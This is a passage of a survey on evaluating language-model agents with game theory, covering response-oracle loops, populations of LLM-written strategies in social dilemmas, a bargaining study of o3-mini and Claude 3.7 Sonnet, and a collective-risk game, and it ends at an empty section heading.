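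Researchers have relied on scripted strategies since the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, tit-for-tat won his first two tournaments and mostly remained successful when they were repeated with modified populations. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) evaluated 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments, some with noise or an uncertain ending. The paper also describes a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, which a team from the University of Southampton won. The team entered many programs that recognised one another by their opening moves, and most of them sacrificed their own scores to help a few. Critics objected that this relied on communication between the prisoners. A developer with many agents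 in a payoff table could use the same tactic.

Analysts can also train new strategies with reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error. Wellman and colleagues describe studies of trading games in which this method produced strategies that earned more than the best hand-written ones. Training is good at exposing weaknesses that nobody thought of, though some of the resulting strategies may be unlike anything a company would deploy.

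### Adding best responses in a loop

The analyst can use the payoff table itself to decide what to train next. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2003 as the *double oracle* method, where an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind generalised it in 2017 as *policy-space response oracles*:

1. Start with a small set of strategies and estimate the payoff table.
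2. Use the table to choose a target, which is a mix of strategies for the partners to play.
3. Train a new strategy that earns as much as possible against partners drawn from the target.
4. Add the new strategy to the set and run the matches needed to fill in its row and column.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the new strategy gains less than some threshold, or until the budget runs out.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the idea with language models that write the new strategies as code.

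Starting from R alone, with an equilibrium as the target, the loop goes through a long series of programs. The best response to R is E. The best response to E is a program that defects in the last two rounds, and so on:

| Everyone plays tit-for-tat but defects in the last... | Payoff | What the best response would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds (R) | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 round (E) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 rounds | 2.6 | 2.8 |
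| ... | ... | ... |
| 9 rounds | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 rounds (H) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After ten additions the loop reaches H and stops, having simulated the backward reasoning from the known last round. The gain from deviating is 0.2 at every stage before the end, so the stopping threshold determines the result. An analyst who ignores gains below 0.25 stops immediately and reports full cooperation, while one who continues until the gain is below 0.1 reports full defection. Neither has miscalculated. The loop doesn't show whether real agents would go through all ten steps, which is an empirical question.

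The result also depends on the choice of target. Suppose the loop starts with R, A and H. If the target is the equilibrium where everyone plays H, the best response is H and the loop stops immediately. If the target is everyone playing R, the best response is E. If the target is the maximum-entropy mix of 5/9 R and 4/9 A, the best response is a program that tests its partner by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the partner retaliates, the program cooperates until the last round and then defects, scoring 3.1 against R. If the partner does not retaliate, it defects from then on, scoring 4.8 against A. Its average is 3.86, compared with 3 for everyone else.

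The target need not be an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues argued that strategies produced by responding to an equilibrium tend to overfit, doing well against a few current opponents and badly against others. One of their alternatives gives every strategy found so far at least a minimum probability. Other options are to respond to an even mix of all the strategies, or only to the newest, which amounts to ordinary self-play training. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which rule is best for a given game.

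Adding a strategy also doesn't always bring the analysis closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In a four-strategy game that Wellman and colleagues use as an illustration, the equilibrium of the first strategy alone has a regret of 3 in the full game. Adding the second and third strategies in order raises the regret to 4 and then 5, and only adding the fourth brings it to zero. The double oracle would have added the fourth strategy straight after the first. Responses can also be trained for something other than their own payoff, which Wellman and colleagues say can steer the search towards equilibria with desired qualities. This variation is promising for measuring cooperation because an analyst could use it to check whether a cooperative equilibrium exists that a search using selfish responses has missed.

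### Thousands of strategies from three models

Willis and colleagues built a population of 9,216 coded strategies by prompting Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The strategies covered three games, each lasting 20 rounds in the main experiments. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and divided equally among its members. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a bonus if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows if they show restraint but disappears permanently if everyone takes the maximum at once. Players see only how many others cooperated in each round.

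The researchers used four synonyms for the collective attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and four for the selfish one, such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested", so that their results wouldn't depend on a single word. They then compared the strategies each synonym produced with those from the other three in its group and with those for the opposite attitude. Nearly all the synonyms produced strategies closer to those of their own group. The exception was "collective" itself, which in the common pool game produced strategies closer to the selfish ones for all three models. Testing only that word would have given misleading results about the effect of cooperative instructions.

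To compare the programs' behaviour, Willis and colleagues gave each one a *fingerprint*, a record of how often it cooperated after each possible history of a game. The game had four players and seven rounds, and in each round zero, one, two or three of the other players could cooperate. There is therefore one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second and 4,096 before the seventh, making 5,461 across all seven rounds. They ran each program 30 times on every history because some programs choose at random.

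| Average cooperation in the public goods fingerprint | Collective prompts | Selfish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

Gemini responded least to the instruction. Its typical collective strategy cooperated roughly only when all three other players had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's needed only one cooperator. These averages can be misleading because three quarters of the histories come just before the last round, when selfish strategies almost always defect. In earlier rounds, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than Claude's or GPT's. The averages also weight all histories equally, including those that would rarely occur in real play.

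The next test measured how groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs from the same model performed as the share of selfish programs varied. The researchers drew 200 random groups for each composition and scored their total payoff from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every member was selfish, apparently because many of its selfish programs start by cooperating. GPT's groups scored close to 0% when most members were selfish. But no model was best in every case. In the common pool game, Gemini did well in every group of four but reached only 50% in groups of 64, even when all the programs had collective prompts.

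Finally, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' programs play in groups of 4 or 64, and each user may then copy the choice of a randomly selected user, with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Selection was moderate, so that even the largest possible payoff gap led to copying only 73% of the time. A small rate of random changes kept all six combinations available. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

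| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4:** welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Share of users with collective prompts | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Groups of 64:** welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Share of users with collective prompts | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish prompts took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the collective risk game is as bad a result as the others, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24%. The populations scored slightly less because a few players still contributed towards a target their groups never reached. When groups are small, a few consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do very well, which encourages others to copy them. The result for large groups held when the researchers quadrupled the number of games per generation and when they made selection four times weaker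 or stronger.

Part of the effect in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. The game doubles contributions whatever the group's size, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, which also makes defecting more tempting in larger groups. The choice of population matters too. Users could copy only six combinations, none of which was an instruction such as "cooperate with those who cooperate, but don't be exploited". In the public goods game with groups of 64, selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of the final population, so rerunning the simulation without GPT would be a useful check.

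Population size can matter separately from group size. Huynh and colleagues found that when the whole population was a single group of six players, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, because a player who contributes less than the rest of its group keeps more. When groups were drawn at random from a population of 30, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high.

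### How much weight each strategy should get

After choosing a population, the analyst must decide how much weight to give each member. If all members get equal weight, the result depends on how many of each kind the analyst happened to include. Marris and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. They generated populations of players who mix the three moves in different proportions, and could make the equally weighted average favour any of the three moves by changing which mixtures were common.

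Weighting strategies by rationality, usually with an equilibrium, suits questions about where incentives might push a population in the long run. But the equilibrium may also depend on the list of strategies, as the examples of E and the duplicate of H showed.

Weighting strategies by likely deployment, as suggested earlier for a firm entering an existing market, also handles duplicates, because an agent listed under two names has its users split between the two entries. For some purposes, this is better than a clone-invariant method, which counts all copies of a strategy as one. If half of all companies deploy R, partners will meet R half the time, but a clone-invariant method ignores this unless the analyst accounts for it in the weights.

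Reliable figures on deployment are hard to get, and a model's share of users may differ from its share of negotiations. The analyst can still report how the conclusion depends on the shares. If *r*, *a* and *h* are the shares of R, A and H among partners, R earns more than H when

$$1.6r > 2a + 0.1h$$

If 10% of partners play A, R does better once more than about 17% of partners play R. If 30% play A, that threshold rises to about 39%. A developer may not know the exact shares but may well know whether R's share is above the threshold.

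### What to report about the population

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with each agent left out in turn, which needs no new matches. For R, A and H, this would show that the outcome at the maximum-entropy equilibrium depends on A. The analyst should also leave out each developer's models as a group, because removing one near-copy at a time may change nothing.

Leaving agents out of the analysis can't reveal a strategy that was never included, such as E when the population is R, A and H. The report should therefore also state how many strategies came from each source, what range of behaviour they span, and how much the best newly trained response gained against the reported equilibrium. Fingerprints like those of Willis and colleagues can show which kinds of behaviour are missing, at least in short games with two actions.

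Finally, the analyst should give a reason for including each group of strategies and, ideally, write down the selection rule before running the matches. Another team can apply and criticise a rule such as "one production model per provider". Without a rule, a reader can't tell whether the analyst added or dropped an agent because of its effect on the result.

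## Welfare and fairness at equilibrium: language models that bargain

The bargaining study by Smithline and colleagues is the most complete application of the method to language models so far. It ranks the agents by regret and also measures how well an agent's partner does at equilibrium and how fairly the two divide the goods.

### The game and the agents

Two players divide a pool of items, and each has private values for them. Each player also has an *outside option*, which is what it receives if the talks fail. A deal loses value with every round of bargaining. A player who accepts a deal worth less than its outside option would have done better to walk away.

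Suppose, for example, that the pool contains two lamps, two chairs and a desk:

| | Each lamp | Each chair | Desk | Whole pool | Outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| **Second player** | 30 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

The total value is largest when each item goes to the player who values it more. The first player then gets the chairs and the desk, worth 80 to it, and the second gets the lamps, worth 60 to it. If deals lose 10% of their value each round and outside options keep theirs, the first player's share is worth 72 in the second round and 47 in the sixth. By then the first player should take its outside option, even though the same division would have suited both players at the start.

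The researchers combined five language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with prompts at seven levels of guidance, which gave 35 possible agents. They kept nine, choosing for each model the levels that best reduced blatant mistakes. They also added six baselines, some scripted and some trained by reinforcement learning.

Fifteen agents form 120 pairings, counting self-play. With about 200 scenarios per pairing, that comes to roughly 24,000 negotiations. The researchers resampled the results to make 1,000 bootstrap games and analysed each at its maximum-entropy equilibrium, following Li and Wellman's framework.

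Choosing the prompts this way is reasonable if a developer would tune the prompt too. But the nine agents then show how the models negotiate close to their best, and somebody who types a one-line instruction may get a worse negotiator. This choice of prompts also casts some doubt on the workshop abstract's conclusion that incremental strategic guidance reduces blatant mistakes, because if more guidance always helped, the researchers could have given every model the most detailed prompt.

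### What the five measures capture

The study adds four other measures because regret doesn't measure how the partner fares. *Total welfare* is the sum of the two players' payoffs, and *Nash welfare* is their product. *Nash welfare above the outside option* is the product of the players' gains compared with walking away. The last measure is whether the division is *envy-free up to one item*, meaning that each player values its own share at least as much as the other's share with some single item removed.

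Here is how four outcomes of the example compare in the first round:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total welfare | Nash welfare | Nash welfare above outside option | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gets chairs and desk, second gets lamps | 80, 60 | 140 | 4,800 | 1,200 | Yes |
| First gets chairs, second gets lamps and desk | 40, 80 | 120 | 3,200 | 0 | Yes |
| First gets everything except one lamp | 90, 30 | 120 | 2,700 | 400 | No |
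| No deal | 50, 20 | 70 | 1,000 | 0 | – |

(The fifth column counts a loss as zero. Otherwise two losses would multiply to a positive number.)

Total welfare captures whether the players find the trades that benefit them both. The second and third outcomes have the same total welfare, although they favour different players and the second leaves one player worse off than no deal. Total welfare also depends on the units used for each player's values. If the second player's values were all ten times as large, total welfare would be highest when that player got everything.

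Nash welfare is higher when the payoffs are more equal, and rescaling one player's values doesn't change which division it ranks first. But it still ranks the second outcome above the third, because it leaves out the outside options. Of the five measures, only Nash welfare above the outside option penalises the second outcome for leaving the first player with less than walking away would. In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, the players choose the division that maximises this product. But this measure gives zero both to a failed negotiation and to a deal that leaves one player a single point below their outside option, so it doesn't distinguish slightly bad deals from very bad ones.

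Envy-freeness concerns only the division of the items. In the second outcome, the first player would rather have the lamps and desk, worth 60 to it, than its own chairs, worth 40. But without the desk, the lamps are worth 20 to it, so the division passes the test. A player can therefore accept a deal it should have refused and still raise its measured fairness.

An analyst can calculate total welfare by adding two entries in the payoff table. The other measures need their own tables, because calculating them from average payoffs would hide unfairness within individual games. For example, if two agents take turns getting 90 and 30, each averages 60. The product of those averages is 3,600, but the average of the products is 2,700.

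To score an agent at equilibrium, the analyst averages the measure over the partners it would meet there:

$$W(s) = \sum_t \sigma^*(t)\, w(s,t)$$

where σ\*(*t*) is the equilibrium probability of partner *t* and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the average of the measure in matches between *s* and *t*. For R (tit-for-tat), A (always cooperates) and H (always defects), this gives:

| Equilibrium | Program | Regret | Partner's payoff | Total welfare | Nash welfare |
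|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R 5/9, A 4/9 | **R** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | **A** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | **H** | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| All H | **R** | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.26 |
| | **A** | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| | **H** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At the cooperative equilibrium, all three programs tie on regret, but the welfare measures separate H from the other two. At the equilibrium of defectors, A has the highest total welfare because it gives its partner 5 points a round and keeps none, so a high total can come from being exploited. R ranks first there on Nash welfare, which is zero for any match in which one side gets nothing.

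None of these measures shows how the players reached their outcome. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people, language models and specialised statistical agents traded coloured chips with private values, all starting from the same random endowments. The people and the language models ended up with similar gains but bargained differently, so two agents that match on welfare can still have different dispositions.

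### o3-mini and the agents that bargained with it

Among the nine language-model agents, o3-mini had the lowest regret, at 0.06, and the next lowest was 17.43. It also led on welfare and fairness. Regret can't be negative, so if 0.06 is the average over the 1,000 bootstrap games, o3-mini's regret was below one point in at least 940 of them, which means it was the best choice or close to it in those games.

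Every agent with positive weight in an equilibrium has zero regret there. The gap between 0.06 and 17.43 therefore suggests that the equilibrium usually consisted almost entirely of o3-mini. In that case, the other eight agents' regrets mostly measure how well they bargain with o3-mini, and o3-mini's welfare score mostly measures how well it bargains with copies of itself. Copies may agree more easily because they make offers in the same style. Repeating the analysis without o3-mini would show how the other agents rank when they face one another.

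A later abstract of the study, on Gabriel Smithline's *Research* page, reports a strong positive correlation between individual effectiveness and the social measures. Part of this correlation is built in, because total welfare includes the agent's own payoff. If the payoffs of agents and their partners were uncorrelated and had the same variance, an agent's payoff would still have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the total. The correlation between an agent's payoff and its partner's would be a fairer test of whether a company that chooses the agent that serves it best also benefits its partners.

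Independent evidence indicates that some of the relationship is real. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 haggled over prices in 15,000 negotiations. Every pairing of buyer and seller faced the same 600 product listings, 200 of which allowed no deal that would benefit both sides. The most effective model opened with an aggressive price, conceded in measured steps, and had both the highest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating buyer had the lowest of both. So an agent that concedes readily doesn't necessarily reach more agreements, and a firm negotiator can be good for total welfare if it also closes at the right time.

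A negotiation that produces more in total could still leave the weaker partner worse off. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, including games in which the players divided items. More capable models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker partners, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models. The bargaining study would have had difficulty detecting this pattern because it included only nine language-model agents and one of them dominated the equilibrium.

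### A bad strategy that beat Claude

One baseline, a rigid script called Tough, scored badly overall, presumably because an agent that won't compromise loses many deals that would have benefited both sides. Yet it was a best response to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents, meaning that no other choice in the table would have done better against them.

Two of the Sonnet agents accepted offers worth less than their outside option in about half of their turns. This explains how Tough, a script that demands nearly everything, could succeed against them, since it does well only if its partner gives in.

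A ranking at equilibrium would hide this weakness. If neither Tough nor Sonnet has much weight there, their payoffs against each other hardly affect anybody's score. H and A have the same relationship in the running example, where H earns 5 a round from A but at most 1.4 from anyone else. A developer planning to deploy one of the Sonnet agents would need to look down that agent's column of the table to see what each partner could earn from it. The strongest opponent was a simple script, which also matters in practice because anyone could write one.

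### Generosity or miscalculation

An agent that accepts a deal worth less than its outside option may be extremely cooperative or may have miscalculated, and the welfare figures would be the same either way. Its partner usually gains from the deal. In the second outcome of the furniture example, the first player gets 10 less than it would by walking away, the second gets 60 more, and total welfare rises from 70 to 120.

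The researchers traced one such acceptance to an arithmetic error that made a bad offer look acceptable. Suppose, for example, that in the second round somebody offers the first player two chairs and a lamp. The items are worth 20 + 20 + 10 = 50, the same as the outside option, but the deal has lost 10% of its value by then, so it is worth only 45. A model that forgets the discount would value the offer at 50, accept it, and lose 5 points.

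One transcript can't explain all the other bad acceptances, but the design of the game also makes generosity an unlikely explanation. Values are private, so the agent doesn't know how much its partner gains from a concession. It is also odd to be generous to a partner that has shown no flexibility. The effect of the prompts is weaker evidence against generosity, because if guidance reduces these acceptances, it may have either corrected the model's arithmetic or made a generous model concede less.

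An analyst could test this directly by stating the current value of each offer in the prompt and leaving everything else unchanged. If the bad acceptances disappeared, the cause would be miscalculation. If they continued, the analyst could tell the agent how much its partner stood to gain, and see whether it accepted larger losses when the partner gained more. Rejections would also help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that is bad at arithmetic should sometimes undervalue an offer and reject a good deal, whereas a generous agent should err only by accepting bad ones.

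A third possibility is that the model habitually goes along with whoever it is talking to. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could usually say what the other side wanted but did not use this knowledge to trade concessions. Outcomes depended more on opening offers and accommodation from one turn to the next than on any plan. Such an agent concedes without misunderstanding the numbers or intending to be generous. The distinction matters to developers because a calculator would fix bad arithmetic but would do little for an agent that sees it is losing and agrees anyway.

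Whatever the cause, the concessions those Sonnet agents made do not justify calling them highly cooperative. An agent that concedes by mistake may stop when its developer improves its arithmetic, so the concessions are weak evidence of what the next version will do.

### Why regrets fell when the baselines entered

Adding the baselines reduced one Sonnet agent's regret from 26.4 to 15.5, even though adding strategies can only raise the best available payoff. Against the same partners, its regret would have stayed the same or gone up.

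The partners must have changed. Either some baselines joined the equilibrium, or they broke the old one by making it profitable to deviate. The same thing happens in the running example when we add E, which plays tit-for-tat but defects in the last round. In a population of R, adding E raises H's regret from 1.6 to 1.8. But that population is then no longer an equilibrium. At the new equilibrium, where everyone plays E, H's regret is 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4, which is lower than before E was added, even though H has not changed.

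The Sonnet agent's regret fell by about 40%, from 26.4 to 15.5, because the set of partners changed, not because the agent improved. Both figures are correct, each for its own set of partners. A regret can depend this much on six agents that hardly anybody would deploy, which is a good reason to publish both figures, along with the equilibrium behind each.

The regrets are also measured in the game's own units. A loss of 17.43 points would be serious if a typical deal were worth 50 points and minor if it were worth 1,000, so dividing regret by the average equilibrium payoff would make it easier to compare across games.

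### Reading the error bars

The study reports its results with ± figures from the 1,000 bootstrap games. If these are the spread across the games divided by √1000, the mistake described earlier, they are about 32 times too small. Readers can check this roughly by comparing the error bar on an average payoff with the standard deviation between single negotiations. With 200 scenarios, the correct standard error is about 7% of that standard deviation, and the mistaken division would reduce it to about 0.2%. An error bar closer to 0.2% probably reflects the mistake.

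Suppose the runner-up's regret of 17.43 came with an error of ±0.2. If that error were the divided figure, the real uncertainty would be about ±6.3. o3-mini would still be well ahead, but a difference of two or three points between agents further down the table would mean very little.

Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the wording of the prompts, because the bootstrap resamples negotiations between fixed agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) suggests how much wording can matter. In its supply-chain negotiations, the developer could tell an agent how patient to be, regardless of what delay actually cost the company. This instruction accounted for 90% of the variance that the analysis explained in how the two sides divided the gains. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

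### The models have changed since

All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a published follow-up with newer models. In June 2026, Smithline's page still listed the full paper as under review, and listed an "iterative meta-game analysis" and work on fine-tuning negotiators as ongoing projects. The workshop abstract named o3-mini and GPT-4o as the best agents, while the later abstract singles out o3-mini.

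Other experiments suggest that newer models rarely make the worst mistakes, at least in simpler negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,800 price negotiations each, with a simulated partner whose limits and behaviour the researchers had specified. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in those cases, and the other did so about once in 600. No model committed serious rule violations, including breaching its own price limit, in more than about 2% of negotiations, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed none.

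This is much better than Sonnet's result, bad acceptances in half of its turns, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the agents in *TERMS-Bench* had to compare one price with one limit, while the earlier agents had to add up several items and allow for delay. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, also had a perfect record on both counts, although it reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible. A perfect record may therefore show mainly that the arithmetic was easy. Finding out whether newer models have overcome Sonnet's weakness would require running them in the original game against Tough.

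The newer models still lose value under pressure. Most of them earned least against the simulated partner that bargained hardest. All 13 did worse when the partner's messages gave informative clues about its attitude than when they didn't, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gains. The researchers attribute this to agents conceding too much to a warm partner and responding badly to a pushy one. The tendency to accommodate seems to have remained after the arithmetic errors went away.

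Good agents now reach agreement too often for the deal rate to distinguish between them. In *TERMS-Bench*, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but captured only 52% of the available gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the maximum total gains before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark of ideally rational negotiators, and the delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. An analyst who reported only the deal rate, or who left out the discount, would have judged these agents almost perfectly cooperative.

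## Telling responsive cooperation from a fixed habit

Agents may do well together for different reasons. R (tit-for-tat) and A (always cooperates) make the same moves in self-play. Only a partner that defects would show that R's cooperation depends on what its partner does, while A's doesn't.

A language model's cooperation can have several explanations. Suppose six copies of a model share a cost equally and all come out ahead. The model might have a habit of splitting things equally, or it might give weight to the other players' payoffs. It might be doing what the prompt seems to ask for, or it might be generous now in order to gain more later. A developer needs to know which, because a habit would continue even when sharing became pointless, while self-interested generosity would stop as soon as it no longer benefited the model.

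Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, provide a formula that shows why self-play reveals so little. They model each agent as if it were maximising

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ is its estimate of player *j*'s payoff, and $x_i$ is its action. The weight θ represents concern for others, and γ represents a tendency to match what others do. When copies of a model all choose the same action, the last term is zero, and a very small change in one player's action hardly affects it. Their play would therefore look the same whether γ was large or small.

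θ shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left in the rule that Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' play. An agent that valued its partners' payoffs for their own sake would have no reason to value them less near the end, so some of the apparent concern for partners is probably long-run self-interest. Obedience to the prompt also affected how the agents played. When the prompt told them to maximise only the current round's payoff, they converged on the Nash equilibrium. Two agents reached the best joint outcome in a bidding game, but their prompt had explained the benefit of both bidding low and advised them to signal cooperation and punish exploitation.

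### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response when the experimenter changes the situation:

| Change to the game | Habit of equal sharing | Concern for others | Obedience to the prompt | Long-run self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the stakes | Gives the same | Gives when it helps others enough | Follows the wording | Gives when it pays |
| Make giving useless to everyone | Still gives | Stops | Gives if the prompt seems to ask for it | Stops |
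| Use partners that never react | Gives the same | Gives if it helps them | Follows the wording | Gives only if its own payoff depends on it |
| Say that only the agent's own payoff matters | Gives the same | Unclear | Gives only when it pays | Little change |

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, add a test that varies whether future partners will learn what the agent did. If the agent gives more when future partners will find out, reputation is part of its motive. They warn that every such test rests on an assumption, here that publicity doesn't also change how much the agent values its partner's welfare. Several tests with different assumptions are therefore more convincing than one.

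*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies a situation where agents lose nothing by helping. The researchers told eight language models to maximise the group's revenue and let them send one another useful information. Some models reached about 80% of the maximum performance, while others stayed below 20%, partly because they withheld information. Self-interest can't explain the withholding, since they gained nothing from it.

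### A group target and a risk of losing everything

Huynh and colleagues applied all four changes in the table to one game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining units with probability *p*. Contributions are not refunded in either case. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round.

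If $x_i$ is player *i*'s total contribution and *X* is the pool, the player's expected payoff is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \ge 120 \\ (1-p)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120 \end{cases}$$

When *p* is below 1, the equilibria follow from three cases. If the pool misses the target, anyone who contributed would have done better to contribute nothing, so the only equilibrium that misses the target is the one where nobody contributes. If the pool exceeds the target, somebody could have contributed 2 units less and the group would still have reached it, so this is not an equilibrium. If the pool is exactly 120, a player's best alternative is to contribute nothing and keep 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, so this is an equilibrium as long as no player contributes more than 40*p*.

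| Risk *p* | Payoff if nobody contributes | Equilibria that reach the target | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | None | 40 |
| 10% | 36 | None | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | Everyone contributes exactly 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 12 | Pool of 120, nobody above 28 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | Pool of 120, nobody above 36 | 20 |

Below 50% risk, the group does best if nobody contributes. Above 50%, it does best by collecting exactly 120. Contributing nothing is still an equilibrium in that case, because one player alone can't raise 120.

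The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. In 550 games, six copies of one model played together across 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%. In another 900 self-play games, the researchers varied the prompt or the sampling, or added questions. In 1,000 games one model played with five scripted partners, and in 1,500 two models shared a group.

### Contributions that hardly changed with the risk

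| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | At 10% risk | At 90% risk | Games reaching the target, all risks | Share of best payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

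Every model except Grok contributed close to an equal share at every positive level of risk. People respond more to the stakes. In the original human experiment with these rules, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Success rates don't show how differently the models played. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's players ended with only 5 units on average, compared with 20 for Gemini's, because they kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's groups failed because, after they had contributed 2 a round for nine rounds, 95% of players contributed nothing in the last. Every one of those groups would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous move.

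A very risk-averse player could reasonably contribute at 10% risk, preferring a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But at zero risk, contributing costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither risk aversion nor concern for others can explain it. Four of the five models still contributed at zero risk, about as much as they did at other levels of risk. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but didn't distinguish between a 10% risk and a 90% risk.

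### Changing the stated goal

Obedience could still explain the contributions at zero risk. The standard prompt said the group "must" reach the target, called the pool a "climate account" and never stated the player's goal. A model could reasonably have concluded that reaching 120 was its task.

Huynh and colleagues first replaced the loaded phrases with neutral ones, and the same four models still contributed at least 18 units each at zero risk. The researchers then added an opening that said the only thing that mattered was the player's own final cash payoff:

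| Average contribution with the selfish goal | Zero risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk, so their earlier zero-risk contributions probably came from how they interpreted the task. But they still gave an equal share at 10% risk, which could reflect strong risk aversion or habit. Only Luna went from low contributions at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Grok's contributions barely changed.

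The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one wording of the goal and had no version in which only the group's payoff mattered. That version would be especially useful at zero risk, where selfish players and players who want the best for the group should all contribute nothing. If contributions fell just as far, that would show the models had needed only a clear goal, whether selfish or not.

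### Correct answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models gave an equal share at low risk because they couldn't work out that it was a bad deal. They asked one player in each of 150 games to compare two outcomes. In the first, the player contributes 2 every round, the group reaches the target and the player keeps 20. In the second, the player contributes nothing, the group fails and the player keeps 40 unless disaster strikes. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%.

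In 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds at 10% risk, these three models said that contributing nothing paid more on average. Yet the players who gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average, almost the same as the 20.3 they contributed at 90% risk. They could evidently make the comparison when asked, but it didn't affect how much they contributed. A risk-averse player could also behave this way, so the contributions at zero risk are still clearer evidence of a default.

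These questions were asked in separate calls, and the answers never entered the game. This separation matters because asking agents about cooperation can change how much they cooperate. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to find out whether shared expectations, strategy or imitation lay behind cooperation. They asked agents in a public goods game what others usually contributed and what people ought to contribute, then included the answers in later prompts. Contributions rose in all four models they tested, by between 0.6 and 1.4 units out of 10.

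### Partners that follow a script

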